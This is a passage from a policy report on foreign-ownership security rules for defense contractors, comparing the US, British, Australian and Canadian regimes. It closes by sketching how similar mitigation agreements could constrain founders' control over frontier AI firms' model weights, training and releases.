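The proposal doesn't specify the remedies. Covington asks whether companies doing unclassified work might need outside directors or even proxy holders. Friedman and colleagues think a company with many contracts may find it simplest to adopt an SSA or SCA for the whole business. A rule written for individual contracts could then lead companies that have never held a clearance to adopt these agreements.

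### AI models as commercial products

The proposed rule exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract puts national security or sensitive data, systems or processes at risk. The department hasn't named that official. Its 2024 instruction gave the decision to the heads of its components, so the Army and the Navy could decide differently about the same product.

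Frontier AI firms sell much the same models to businesses and governments. If the Pentagon bought access to one as a commercial service, this rule would not require the firm to disclose its foreign owners, however large the contract, unless the official overrode the exemption. A model that reads military personnel or logistics files seems a fairly obvious case for overriding it. A model built specially for the military might not count as commercial, and a firm that needed access to classified information would still need a clearance.

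The exemption seems inconsistent with the department's argument in the proposal that foreign influence depends on who owns a company and not necessarily on what the company sells. By that logic, a foreign investor in an AI firm is just as dangerous when the firm also sells the product to the public.

A separate law, the defense act signed in December 2025, already bars the department from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The exemption therefore matters more for investors from other countries, such as a Gulf government's investment fund with a large stake in an American AI firm.

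Even if the official revoked the exemption, the remedy would be tied to the Pentagon's contract and would end when the contract did. The phrase "risk to national security" is broad enough to cover an investor's influence over which models the firm trains or releases, but an office buying software has little reason to look into that influence.

### How many companies?

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 entities, including 21,511 small businesses, but this estimate is mostly guesswork. Contract data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 show that an average of 3,774 entities a year had noncommercial awards above $5 million. The department multiplied that number by two, assuming two bidders for each award, and then by five, assuming five subcontractors for each winner.

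That sum counts subcontractors for losing bidders and omits the bidders themselves. Counting two bidders per award (7,548) and five subcontractors for each winner (18,870) gives 26,418. The true number could be lower still, because many subcontracts are worth less than $5 million and some companies work for several contractors. It could also be higher, because the department assumed that no commercial contract would lose its exemption.

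DCSA handles about 2,000 FOCI cases a year and expects about 41,000, classified and unclassified combined, once the new system is running, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Recent DCSA Updates Regarding Expansion of FOCI Requirements to Unclassified Government Contracts*. Friedman and colleagues report that the new reviews would cover up to $200 billion in purchases that now need no such review.

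In an earlier plan, DCSA (2024) expected its counterintelligence office's reviews of companies under FOCI to rise from just over 200 a year to 4,300. Even with a planned increase from ten analysts to 80, each analyst would handle about 54 reviews a year instead of about 20, and the deadline for each review would fall from 25 days to 12.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In 2019 CFIUS expected its caseload to quadruple to more than 1,000 a year (Walters, 2019, *Committee on Foreign Investment May Not Be Able to Handle Its Exploding*), but it handled only 347 filings in 2025. A shortfall that large is less likely here, because every company covered by the new rule would have to submit its form, while many investors can choose whether to file with CFIUS. The 2024 instruction lets DCSA reuse reviews less than a year old if the ownership hasn't changed, which could save some work.

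### What the official estimate leaves out

The department estimates that paperwork costs about $7.4 million for the SF 328 and about $0.7 million for the online system. It adds $168,534 a year for bidders to check that their information is current, assuming an employee needs about ten minutes per bid. Even if the 37,740 entities bore all of these costs, each would pay an average of about $218.

CODSIA objects that a company with private equity or foreign investors can't certify its ownership in ten minutes, because lawyers may have to trace it through several countries first. That seems right for companies with complicated ownership, though a family firm with two American shareholders could probably finish in that time.

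The larger omission is the cost of the remedies, which the department declared "outside of the scope" of the rule. If, purely for illustration, half of the 4,300 companies in DCSA's plan each needed one outside director at $50,000 a year, the fees alone would come to roughly $108 million, or 13 times the official paperwork costs. Officials may prefer cheaper measures, but the department's estimate leaves out most of what companies would pay. Covington notes that the proposal also doesn't say whether companies could recover any of these costs from the government.

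### The comments and Congress

The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the Federal Register's count was 36 comments as of July 12. Industry groups mostly supported the aim but criticized the procedure. CODSIA wanted a pilot program first, public time limits for DCSA's reviews, and more flexible deadlines for remedies. It objected most strongly to the 90-day deadline. A remedy that changes investors' rights or the makeup of a board needs the consent of people the company doesn't control, and the 204-day average from 2017 suggests that 90 days would often be too short.

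In *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, asked the department to extend the rule to commercial purchases and find a way to screen much smaller contracts.

Covington expected a final rule before the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, a Senate committee's version of the next defense authorization act would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). As of July, the full Senate had not acted on the bill.

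### Can DCSA handle it?

The case for expansion is strong in principle, because an owner's influence extends beyond classified work. A hostile owner can copy unclassified designs or stop making a part the military needs. According to FDD, the Air Force had to cancel a $420 million contract for "bunker-buster" bomb parts in 2018 because the manufacturer had ties to Viktor Vekselberg, a Russian billionaire under US sanctions. An ownership check before the award might have prevented the cancellation.

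Some of FDD's other examples are less relevant. It cites Microsoft's use of engineers in China to work on Defense Department cloud systems, but that was a staffing problem that a list of Microsoft's shareholders would not have revealed.

The doubts about DCSA's capacity are just as serious. It already can't complete all the inspections its own guidelines require, and under the new rule it would also have to check that thousands of newly covered companies keep their promises. DCSA says on its website that it has the resources it needs and "stands ready".

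A late review would also do more damage under the new rule than a late inspection does now, because the contract couldn't go ahead until the review was done. CODSIA suggests letting an award proceed if the company filed on time and DCSA hasn't found a risk that can't be mitigated. This would protect honest bidders from agency delays, but it would also help a hostile investor hiding behind a chain of shell companies, since the most tangled ownership takes the longest to review. A safer rule would let routine extensions go ahead but hold new awards that involve sensitive systems until the review is done.

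If the $5 million threshold applies to each contract separately, as CODSIA wants the department to confirm, a company with ten $4 million contracts would never have to disclose its owners. The Senate's $500,000 threshold would cover that company, but also many small firms whose owners nobody has reason to worry about. Applying the $5 million threshold to the total value of each company's contracts would cover it too, and would give DCSA far fewer forms to read than the Senate's proposal.

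## How do Britain, Australia and Canada insulate foreign-owned defense firms?

Britain, Australia and Canada also let foreigners own companies that handle military secrets. Britain and Australia define foreign influence almost as the United States does, counting the power to influence a company even if nobody uses it. But all three countries rely less than DCSA does on a standard set of agreements. Britain also has powers that DCSA's agreements don't provide, including a veto it holds as a shareholder.

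### Britain's special shares

The British government owns a single £1 share in BAE Systems plc, the parent of the American contractor BAE Systems Inc. The share carries no vote. But under BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), the company's constitution, the other shareholders can't change certain rules without the government's written consent:

- No foreign person may hold shares carrying more than 15 percent of the votes.
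- The chief executive and a majority of the directors must be British.
- A board meeting is valid only if most of the directors present and able to vote are British.

If an American fund builds up an 18 percent stake in BAE, the directors must tell it to sell down to 15 percent, normally within 21 days. The fund can't vote the shares covered by the notice in the meantime, and if it refuses to sell them, the company sells them and gives it the proceeds. The fund can't easily avoid the limit by splitting the stake with an ally, because BAE's articles also count shares whose votes the fund can influence by agreement.

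The limit used to be much tighter. In 1985, when the government was about to sell its remaining ordinary shares in the company, then called British Aerospace, a minister told Parliament that foreigners could hold no more than 15 percent in total and that every director had to be British (Hansard, 1985). The government raised the total to 29.5 percent in 1989 after discussions with the European Commission (Hansard, 1989). The current articles cap each foreign holder's stake but not the total, so foreigners could own most of BAE between them as long as they didn't act together.

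Rolls-Royce, which makes the nuclear propulsion for British submarines, has a similar share with an extra power. Under Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022), the company needs the government's consent to wind itself up or to sell a material part of its submarine nuclear business or of the whole group. "Material" means at least 25 percent of the net assets or average profits. Smaller sales are added together only if they are connected, so the company could sell a fifth of the nuclear business one year and a fifth of the rest later without consent if the two sales were unrelated. The share was still in issue at the end of 2025, according to Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026).

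In one routine use of the Rolls-Royce share, the government consented in 1990 to a rule change that made it easier for foreigners to invest through depositary receipts, which are certificates representing shares (Hansard, 1990). The veto probably matters mainly because it discourages companies from proposing things the government would refuse.

A special share doesn't let the government appoint directors or have a say over budgets. It keeps a company from coming under foreign control, so it doesn't help with one that is already foreign-owned.

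### The British clearance

Britain's basic tool for foreign-owned companies is the facility security clearance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) requires one for each site where a supplier keeps British material classified secret or above. A company can bid without a clearance but can't receive the contract until it has one.

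At least half the directors of the company's board, or of its British management board, must be British nationals living in the United Kingdom. If the board is split evenly, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority if the site holds particularly large amounts of classified material or the contract concerns critical national infrastructure. One British director must be responsible for security and pass government vetting.

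This is a weaker safeguard than an SSA's outside directors, because the minimum covers directors' nationality and residence but not their independence. A British executive of the foreign parent could count toward the half. The ministry must also satisfy itself that neither the owner nor the foreign directors can exert improper influence, so it could still object to a board that met the minimum.

Otherwise the owner can run the business much as it likes. The supplier must report any foreign purchase that raises a holding to 5 percent or more, in advance where possible. Inspectors visit every two years if the site holds secret material and every year if it holds top secret material. A foreign-owned American contractor is due for a review every year, whichever it holds. After a serious lapse, the supplier can lose its contract or its clearance, and individuals may face prosecution.

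Suppliers may not publicize that they have a clearance, so outsiders can't count the foreign-owned ones, let alone check how well the system works.

### Cobham and Ultra Electronics

The British government can demand much more when a foreign buyer wants a particularly sensitive company. In August 2021 Cobham, a defense company owned by the American private equity firm Advent International, agreed to buy Ultra Electronics, a British maker of defense electronics. The price was £2.6 billion, according to Janes' *UK CMA finishes review of Cobham's bid for Ultra Electronics*.

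The Enterprise Act 2002 let the business secretary intervene on national security grounds. The secretary could send the merger for a longer investigation or accept undertakings, which are binding promises from the companies. He accepted undertakings on July 6, 2022, with two small changes to the published draft, one of which relaxed the vetting of some employees (UK government, *Notice of Acceptance of Undertakings Given by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited*).

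The UK government's *Enterprise Act 2002 Undertakings* set two levels of protection. For Ultra's British business as a whole, half the directors had to be British citizens living in the UK, and the chair had to be British. No restricted information could go to Advent or abroad without written approval.

Ultra then had three months to move its most sensitive contracts, with the staff, equipment and intellectual property they needed, into one or more separate British subsidiaries. The document calls each subsidiary a "SecureCo" and uses the American terms for its directors. Every director must be a British citizen living in Britain. The chair and a majority of the board must be independent outside directors with no earlier commercial ties to Advent or Cobham, and they must have been British from birth, with no other citizenship. Cobham appoints a minority of inside directors and can replace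 them at any time.

The government also appoints one director, which DCSA doesn't do under an SSA or a proxy agreement. This director can block decisions that would seriously affect the sensitive work, including cuts to security budgets and staff. On a board with four outside directors, two inside directors and the government's director, such a decision would need the votes of three of the five directors whom Cobham didn't appoint, including the government's director. An American owner that quietly refused to pay for a test chamber would therefore need the government's agreement if the refusal endangered a sensitive contract, provided that the plan came before the board.

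The government's director must report security concerns to the ministry within two business days and may pass on company papers. Officials who negotiate contracts aren't allowed to see those papers, to keep the ministry from using them to bargain down prices. The director's duties to the company come before those to the government, except on confidentiality, whereas American proxy holders must put the national interest first. The British version fits ordinary company law better, but it could oblige the government's director to support a decision that is good for the company but bad for the country.

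### A promise to keep supplying

The Ultra undertakings also address the risk that the owner will stop providing something the armed forces need. Ultra promised to keep providing the listed services as long as they remain in use and the government wants to buy them on reasonable terms. It cannot move the listed work abroad without approval.

The promise covers services for their whole working lives, but for products Ultra promised only to meet its contracts and keep the capability to do so. Where the companies promised to "procure" a result, such as keeping enough capability, they don't have to take steps that would materially harm their own interests or cost an unreasonable amount. An owner that wanted to save money could dispute the meaning of those exceptions at length.

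Enforcement is strong, however. Officials can inspect sites unannounced, and an independent security controller has to certify compliance every year. If there is a material breach of the rules on the sensitive subsidiaries, or if the government reasonably decides that Advent's continued control is likely to do serious harm to national security, it can require the owner to:

- give it access to the equipment, source code and know-how
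- train others to do the work, at the companies' expense
- sell the subsidiary at fair market value, to an independent buyer or to someone the government names, which could be the government itself

Britain imposed these terms on an investor from the United States, its closest ally, and one of them guarded against control by the American government. The owners promised not to do anything that would bring the sensitive technology under US arms export rules, which could have let Washington decide where Britain sent its own equipment. An allied government's laws can give it influence through an owner even when the owner means no harm.

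The undertakings last until Advent gives up control, and the government can require the buyer of any part of Ultra that does government work to accept equivalent terms. The rule on buyers soon became relevant. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) lists orders on the sale of Ultra Nuclear and Ultra PMES to other groups. The undertakings had named a former PMES site in Staffordshire as an example of where Ultra did sensitive work.

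Those orders come from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the newer law that covers most such deals. It lets ministers attach conditions to an acquisition, block it or unwind it. Buyers in listed sectors must notify the government, and suppliers with a facility clearance count as critical suppliers under the act. According to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and made only nine final orders. Eight of them let the deal go ahead on conditions, according to the law firm Katten. The conditions ministers use include controls on information and guarantees of supply.

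AI is among the sectors with compulsory notification, but Goodwin reports that proposed reforms would narrow the requirement for AI and widen it for data centers. Without notification, a minister can't easily attach conditions to an investment.

### Australia and the two sides of Austal

Australian companies that want sensitive defense work generally join the Defence Industry Security Program. The Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)* (2023) defines FOCI more broadly than the United States does, because it includes power that a foreign interest couldn't currently exercise and anything else contrary to national security.

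An applicant must declare its foreign directors and shareholders, and do so again when its ownership changes or might soon change. The Australian Department of Defence says the resulting assessment informs the officials who buy goods and services. It therefore works more like the Pentagon's proposed rule for unclassified contracts than like DCSA's standard agreements. Each member appoints a chief security officer, assesses itself every year and undergoes audits. The law firm MinterEllison warns that a company that commits a breach can lose its membership and its existing contracts.

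Australia's stronger controls on owners come from foreign investment review, in which the Treasurer decides after advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board. In this system, Austal, a shipbuilder in Western Australia, is a company that needs protection from foreign owners. Austal is also the foreign owner of a yard in Alabama that builds ships for the US Navy under an American mitigation agreement.

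The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha owned 9.9 percent of Austal. It also had a swap, a contract that gave it the gains and losses on another 9.9 percent without the shares, according to Austal (2025). On December 12, 2025, Australia's Treasurer let Hanwha raise its direct stake to 19.9 percent but no further. The Australian Treasury's *Foreign investment decision* (2025) described the conditions of the approval only as strict. Smith reported in *Austal and Hanwha* that they limit Hanwha's access to sensitive intellectual property and set "stringent criteria" for anyone it nominates to the board.

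The Australian government didn't tell Austal what conditions it had placed on Hanwha. This seems a poor way to enforce them, because Austal's staff control access to design files and need to know which ones Hanwha may not see. An American mitigation agreement avoids this problem because the company signs it along with the owner.

Free Malaysia Today's *Australia approves Hanwha's larger stake in Austal with strict conditions* (2025) reports that Hanwha said CFIUS had also cleared it to hold 19.9 percent. Hanwha claimed that Washington wouldn't object if it bought the whole company. Austal asked CFIUS about this and never got a reply, according to the trade report *Hanwha gets nod from Australian Government to increase investment in Austal*. Austal's board therefore had to plan for a large new shareholder without either government telling it directly what that shareholder was allowed to do.

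Austal noted in Capital Brief's *Treasurer approves Hanwha's increased shareholding in Austal* that a bid for control would require a new Australian review and DCSA's approval. A successful bid could also change what information the Alabama yard may access. A minority stake like Hanwha's doesn't by itself disqualify an Australian-owned company with an SSA from the exemption for close allies, but a Hanwha majority would, because the exemption doesn't cover South Korea.

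### Canada

Canada's Contract Security Program screens companies that bid on or win government contracts involving protected or classified information, assets or sites. "Protected" information is sensitive but not classified, so Canada screens some companies that would not need a facility clearance in the United States.

Only Canadian companies and their staff in Canada can get a security clearance, according to the law firm Fasken's *It was just a simple corporate restructure* (2023). Even a company that operates entirely in Canada may have trouble getting or renewing one if the clearance program finds that it is under foreign ownership, control or influence. The owner can keep running the business but risks losing the government as a customer.

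The program's approach to foreign owners was still unfinished in 2019, when an official evaluation recommended a new risk framework that would include foreign ownership (Public Services and Procurement Canada). The evaluation also counted five security breaches, all of which the program considered low risk. Like the American figures, this count is weak evidence about foreign owners.

The Investment Canada Act gives the government power over the owner. The government can review a foreign investment on national security grounds even if the investor takes only a minority stake. The federal cabinet can then block the investment, attach conditions or order the investor to sell. As in Britain, these conditions can cover supply or the location of work, neither of which a clearance decision alone can guarantee.

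### The four countries compared

| | United States | Britain | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Foreign power over a company that needs a clearance | Keeping secret material on site; a risky acquisition; special shares apply all the time | Joining the defense program; a foreign investment that needs review | A contract with security requirements; a risky foreign investment |
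| Whom the state appoints or approves | Proxy holders, trustees or outside directors | A vetted director for security; at Ultra, also a director of its own | Can set criteria for an investor's board nominee, as at Austal | The company and its staff, through security screening |
| What the owner may still decide | Most business matters under an SSA; a few fundamental ones under a proxy agreement | Most business matters, but Ultra's owner can't withdraw listed services or move the work abroad | Business matters, within any conditions on its investment | Business matters, within any conditions on its investment |
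| How the state enforces the rules | Inspections; loss of clearance and contracts | Inspections; loss of clearance; prosecution; at Ultra, a forced sale | Self-assessments and audits; loss of membership and contracts | Loss of clearance; an order to sell |

The American system has the most developed rules for keeping an owner away from secrets day to day. But it depends heavily on the company wanting to keep its clearance, because an owner can escape those rules by having the company give up classified work. In Britain, giving up defense contracts wouldn't have freed BAE from its special share or Advent from the Ultra undertakings.

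Unlike any of the American agreements, the Rolls-Royce share also restricts domestic owners. Even if British investors held every ordinary share, they would need the government's consent to sell the submarine reactor business.

Special shares are hard to introduce once a company is private, though. Britain wrote its BAE share into the company's articles when it was selling the company. A government that doesn't own the company has to bargain for a share, as the United States did when a Japanese company wanted to buy U.S. Steel. A veto also can't force a company to act. Britain could use its Rolls-Royce share to block a sale of the reactor business, but not to make the company invest in it.

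Supply promises partly fill that gap, and CFIUS sometimes asks for them too. The forced sale makes the Ultra version more credible because, unlike revoking a clearance, it would remove the owner and keep the factory working. A sale would still need a buyer who could run the business and whom the government trusted, and for a very specialized company there might be only one or two.

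## What would such an agreement look like at a frontier AI firm?

An AI firm with foreign shareholders can sign one of DCSA's existing agreements if it wants classified work, and the agreement would protect that work. A new kind of agreement would be needed to keep an American founder or parent company away from a firm's most dangerous decisions. It could copy the design of DCSA's agreements, but it would need another legal basis, because the foreign-ownership rules don't apply to Americans.

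### Who owns the leading firms?

Americans hold most of the power at the best-known American AI firms, and the foreign investors are minority shareholders.

| Firm | Who has most power over the board | Known foreign investors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters | Samsung and SK hynix, among others |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors | SoftBank, with about 11 percent, and MGX |
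| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with about 82 percent of the votes | Gulf funds that invested in xAI |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | Only those who own Alphabet shares |

Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before SpaceX went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX expected his share to fall to about 82.4 percent afterwards, according to its *S-1/A*, which is still enough for him to decide nearly any shareholder vote alone.

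Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A foreign fund that bought 12 percent of the public voting shares would therefore have only about 6 percent of those votes. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but these generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so DCSA would need to watch for such sales.

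The figures for foreign stakes are much less reliable. The 11 percent figure for SoftBank comes from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an unsigned online dossier that also lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, as an investor. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, names the two South Korean chipmakers but doesn't give the size of their stakes. Gulf funds also invested in Anthropic while it was private, but their current holdings are unclear.

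At least three of the four firms do classified work or are preparing for it. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* is a job advertisement for someone to run security for the company's compartmented intelligence and special access programs. Information in both categories is proscribed, so under an SSA OpenAI would normally need a national interest determination. A second OpenAI advertisement, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, calls for expert knowledge of the operating manual for cleared contractors. A job-board copy of an Anthropic advertisement mentions "the company's Facility Security Clearances". The Pentagon has cleared xAI's model Grok for classified use, according to Particle's *OpenAI Recasts Data Center Strategy as Pentagon Clears xAI's Grok*, but approving a product does not clear the company that makes it.

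No mitigation agreement at any of these firms appears to be public. The firms may need only a minimal one if their foreign shareholders can't choose a director.

### What the existing agreements would cover

SoftBank's stake would probably require only a board resolution if the OpenAI Foundation does choose all the directors. If SoftBank gained a right to a board seat, the usual remedy would be a security control agreement (SCA).

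An investor can also avoid the stricter forms of agreement by giving up voting rights. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that the AI chipmaker Cerebras moved to nonvoting shares while CFIUS was reviewing an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company.

Suppliers can also influence frontier AI firms, which need enormous amounts of computing power. Some suppliers also lend to these firms or own part of them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the American chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. A foreign supplier in the same position would have considerable leverage even with no votes. For influence that doesn't come from ownership, the regulation in the eCFR suggests giving independent directors specific oversight duties or setting up a special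 security committee.

All these measures protect classified information and contracts, and export-controlled information. A company's decision to train a more dangerous model is normally neither classified nor export-controlled, so a foreign director could discuss and vote on it.

Export controls could extend the protection to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on two Anthropic models for about two weeks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and locked out its own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. If the same order had covered a firm under an SSA or SCA, the firm's security committee would have had to keep the models' controlled technical data from the foreign investor. But the controls would also have shut out many of the firm's engineers.

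### One firm, two shareholders

Suppose the founder and chief executive of an American AI firm holds 60 percent of the votes. A foreign fund holds 12 percent and has a contractual right to one board seat. Employees and the public hold the remaining 28 percent.

If the firm wants a clearance, it would need a Security Control Agreement (SCA) because the fund has a board seat. The firm would then add at least one outside director and a government security committee.

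Without the contractual right, the answer would depend on how the firm elects directors. Under ordinary voting, the founder's 60 percent fills every seat, so a board resolution would be enough. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate. A shareholder then needs more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes to be sure of one seat out of *n*. The threshold is 12.5 percent on a board of seven, just out of the fund's reach, but 11.1 percent on a board of eight, so adding one seat could move the firm up a rung of the ladder.

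None of the foreign-ownership measures applies to the founder, who is American. If the founder were French, the same 60 percent would lead to a special security agreement (SSA), a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

### Translating the design

DCSA already adapts its templates to each business. A version for the founder would need much larger changes, starting with what it protects. Something has to take the place of classified information, and the obvious candidate is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. But a founder can do a lot of harm without copying anything, so the agreement would also have to cover decisions. A workable list of protected matters might be:

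- access to the weights of the most capable models, and any transfer of them outside the firm's secure systems
- training runs above an agreed size
- using an unreleased model inside the firm, especially to do AI research
- releasing a model or removing its safeguards
- training a model to favor the founder, or anyone else, in secret

The agreement should stop the founder from copying the weights or deciding protected matters alone. A rule against knowing how the models work would be pointless, because the founder probably knows already and may have helped to build them. Someone also has to decide which models the agreement covers, as officials decide which documents to classify. A fixed threshold of computing power would be easy to check but would soon be out of date, so the committee should be able to add models that do worryingly well on tests.

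The other parts translate more easily:

| Part of the agreement | Defense contractor | AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is kept out | The foreign owner and its affiliates | The founder and the founder's other companies |
| Who approves the independent directors | DCSA | A government body that understands AI |
| What the committee controls | Classified and export-controlled matters | The protected matters listed above |
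| Key employees | Facility security officer and technology control officer | Heads of model security and safety testing |
| What the owner keeps | Profits, and most business decisions under an SSA | The same |

The approved directors would need different backgrounds from the retired officers common on defense boards. At least one should be able to judge the quality of a safety test, and another should have run a secure facility. DCSA's rule against earlier ties to the company would exclude its former researchers, who might be a large share of the qualified candidates in such a small field.

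The firm might not trust the government to choose directors, either. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A firm that had just won such a case wouldn't want the same department to approve its directors. An independent agency that could reject candidates only for stated reasons would be safer.

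The committee's chair should have to agree before the firm hires or dismisses either of the two key employees. Requiring the chair's approval for their pay would also be sensible, though the Pentagon refused to do this for security officers when GAO suggested it. The visit rules would have to change too, because the founder, unlike a foreign parent's staff, works in the building, and nobody could log every conversation. The firm could instead require the founder to put any instruction about a protected matter in writing and send the committee a copy.

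The founder would still choose the products, set prices, hire most of the staff and sell shares at will.

### A proxy-style version

In the stricter version, the founder gives the 60 percent to three proxy holders. They outvote everyone else by 60 to 40 at an ordinary shareholders' meeting. If the firm's charter requires two-thirds to change certain rules, they need more votes, and the foreign fund's 12 percent would be enough.

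The proxy holders take three seats on a board of seven. The fund fills one, and the holders choose the other three directors. DCSA's predecessor didn't let anyone be an officer of both the contractor and its owner. By the same logic, a founder would have to step down as chief executive. If the agreement made an exception and the holders chose the founder as one of their three directors, the founder and the fund's director would have two of the seven votes. Even if the other two directors chosen by the holders joined them and they won four to three, the holders could replace those two directors and the founder.

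Using that power could be difficult. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Proxy holders with 60 percent of the votes might face the same threat from employees.

The founder's reserved decisions would also need to change. DCSA's template lets an owner ask for a sale or a dissolution and obliges the holders to help. The founder could use this power to have the weights sold to another company the founder controls. The committee should therefore have to approve any deal that transfers the weights, and the buyer should have to accept the same agreement.

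### An SSA-style version

Under the looser version, the founder keeps the votes and stays on as chief executive. The board could have nine members: four outside directors, the founder, one other person the founder chooses, the fund's director and two other officers. The outside directors would outnumber the three who represent shareholders, as DCSA requires at a contractor.

In this agreement, the founder has to count as an inside director rather than an officer. Under an ordinary SSA, cleared officers who are directors also sit on the security committee, so a founder who counted as an officer would help run the committee meant to restrain the founder. The committee then has six members: the outside directors and the two other officers.

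| Proposal | Who decides | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut subscription prices | Board | Founder, founder's nominee, two officers, fund's director (5) | Outside directors (4) | Passes |
| The same, but the fund objects | Board | Founder, founder's nominee, two officers (4) | Outside directors, fund's director (5) | Fails |
| Release a model that failed a safety test | Committee | Two officers (2) | Outside directors (4) | Fails |
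| The same, with two outside directors absent | Committee | Two officers (2) | Outside directors (2) | Tie |

As the second row shows, the foreign fund's director has the deciding vote whenever the founder and the outside directors disagree about business and the officers back the founder. An agreement meant to restrain the founder would therefore make the fund more powerful. It would be better to let the founder break deadlocks on ordinary business, with the fund's director not voting. Giving the founder another seat and adding an outside director wouldn't solve the problem, because each side would have five of the 11 votes and the founder's side would still need the fund's.

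In the last row, a tie stops the release if the agreement requires the committee's approval, but the release goes ahead if the committee has to object to stop it. Requiring approval is safer for releases and large training runs, though the committee would have to meet far more often than the four times a year that is usual at a defense contractor.

The agreement must also stop the founder from using the 60 percent to dismiss the outside directors or add enough new seats to outvote them. With those protections, the founder could lose a vote on a dangerous model while still running nearly everything else.

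This version also suits a parent company better. Google DeepMind relies on Alphabet for computers and money, so it would struggle to meet the proxy agreement's condition that a company be able to survive without its owner.

### Four arrangements that already exist

TikTok's American joint venture, formed in January 2026, moved the sensitive functions into a separate company. The Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept 19.9 percent, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15 percent each. The deal therefore reduced one foreign owner's influence partly by selling a stake to another foreign investor. The venture has a majority-American board and is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and retraining the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses. An AI firm could similarly put its weights in a separate company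 and let the founder run the business that sells access to them. This separation would be harder than TikTok's because the same researchers often work on both the models and the products.

The US government received its special share in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A separate national security agreement committed the companies to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and the government can appoint a director. A similar share at an AI firm could let the government veto releases or transfers of weights, and it would bind an American founder as much as a foreign fund. In July 2026 officials were discussing government stakes in AI labs, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear whether they would ask for a veto. If the government also owned ordinary shares, it would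 profit from the releases it was supposed to judge.

OpenAI made its commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits. This arrangement is probably the closest existing match to the SSA-style committee, and it defines the directors' loyalty more clearly than DCSA's agreements do. But neither state approves the directors, and when the commitments took effect, the foundation and the business had the same directors except for the committee's chair.

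Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. On a board of seven, the trust would choose at least four, more than the number of outside directors under most SSAs. But it has no general vote on other shareholder matters, on which the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the people it is supposed to check could remove that constraint. A foreign owner has no such power over its agreement with DCSA. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

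### Proposals that come close

Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that foreigners should own more of the leading AI firms. A foreign government with shares in an American firm would have less reason to race against it or to fear being left out. Bostrom suggests a possible limit of about 20 percent for any one country, and several classes of shares. For example, Class A shares might have one vote each, Class B ten and Class C 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but the firm could reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C to founders and other key parties.

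Such large differences in votes could easily restore founder control. If a firm had 9,000 Class A shares, 990 Class B and ten Class C, the Class C holders would own 0.1 percent of the company but have about 35 percent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and would prefer votes to be widely spread.

Bostrom's aim is nearly the opposite of DCSA's, since he wants foreign shareholders to have some influence. Both aims could still be met if foreign investors voted on ordinary business while a committee like the one above handled the protected matters. The two aims would conflict over data centers, though. Bostrom would spread them across several countries, as far as security allows, to make it harder for the United States to seize the company. That would put the weights within reach of other governments.

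Fan and Nguyen are more concerned with how AI firms govern themselves. They propose amending state corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee, modeled on the audit committees of public companies, with three independent directors who are all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance plan to the board, require regular audits and set up a way to hold managers to the plan. To help companies find members, the venture capital industry's association could publish a list of willing researchers.

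This proposal would cover an American founder, which DCSA's agreements can't do. But at the hypothetical firm, the founder, with 60 percent of the votes, could replace all three members at the next election, and the proposal gives them no clear veto over a release. An SSA-style agreement would give the members a veto and protect them from dismissal.

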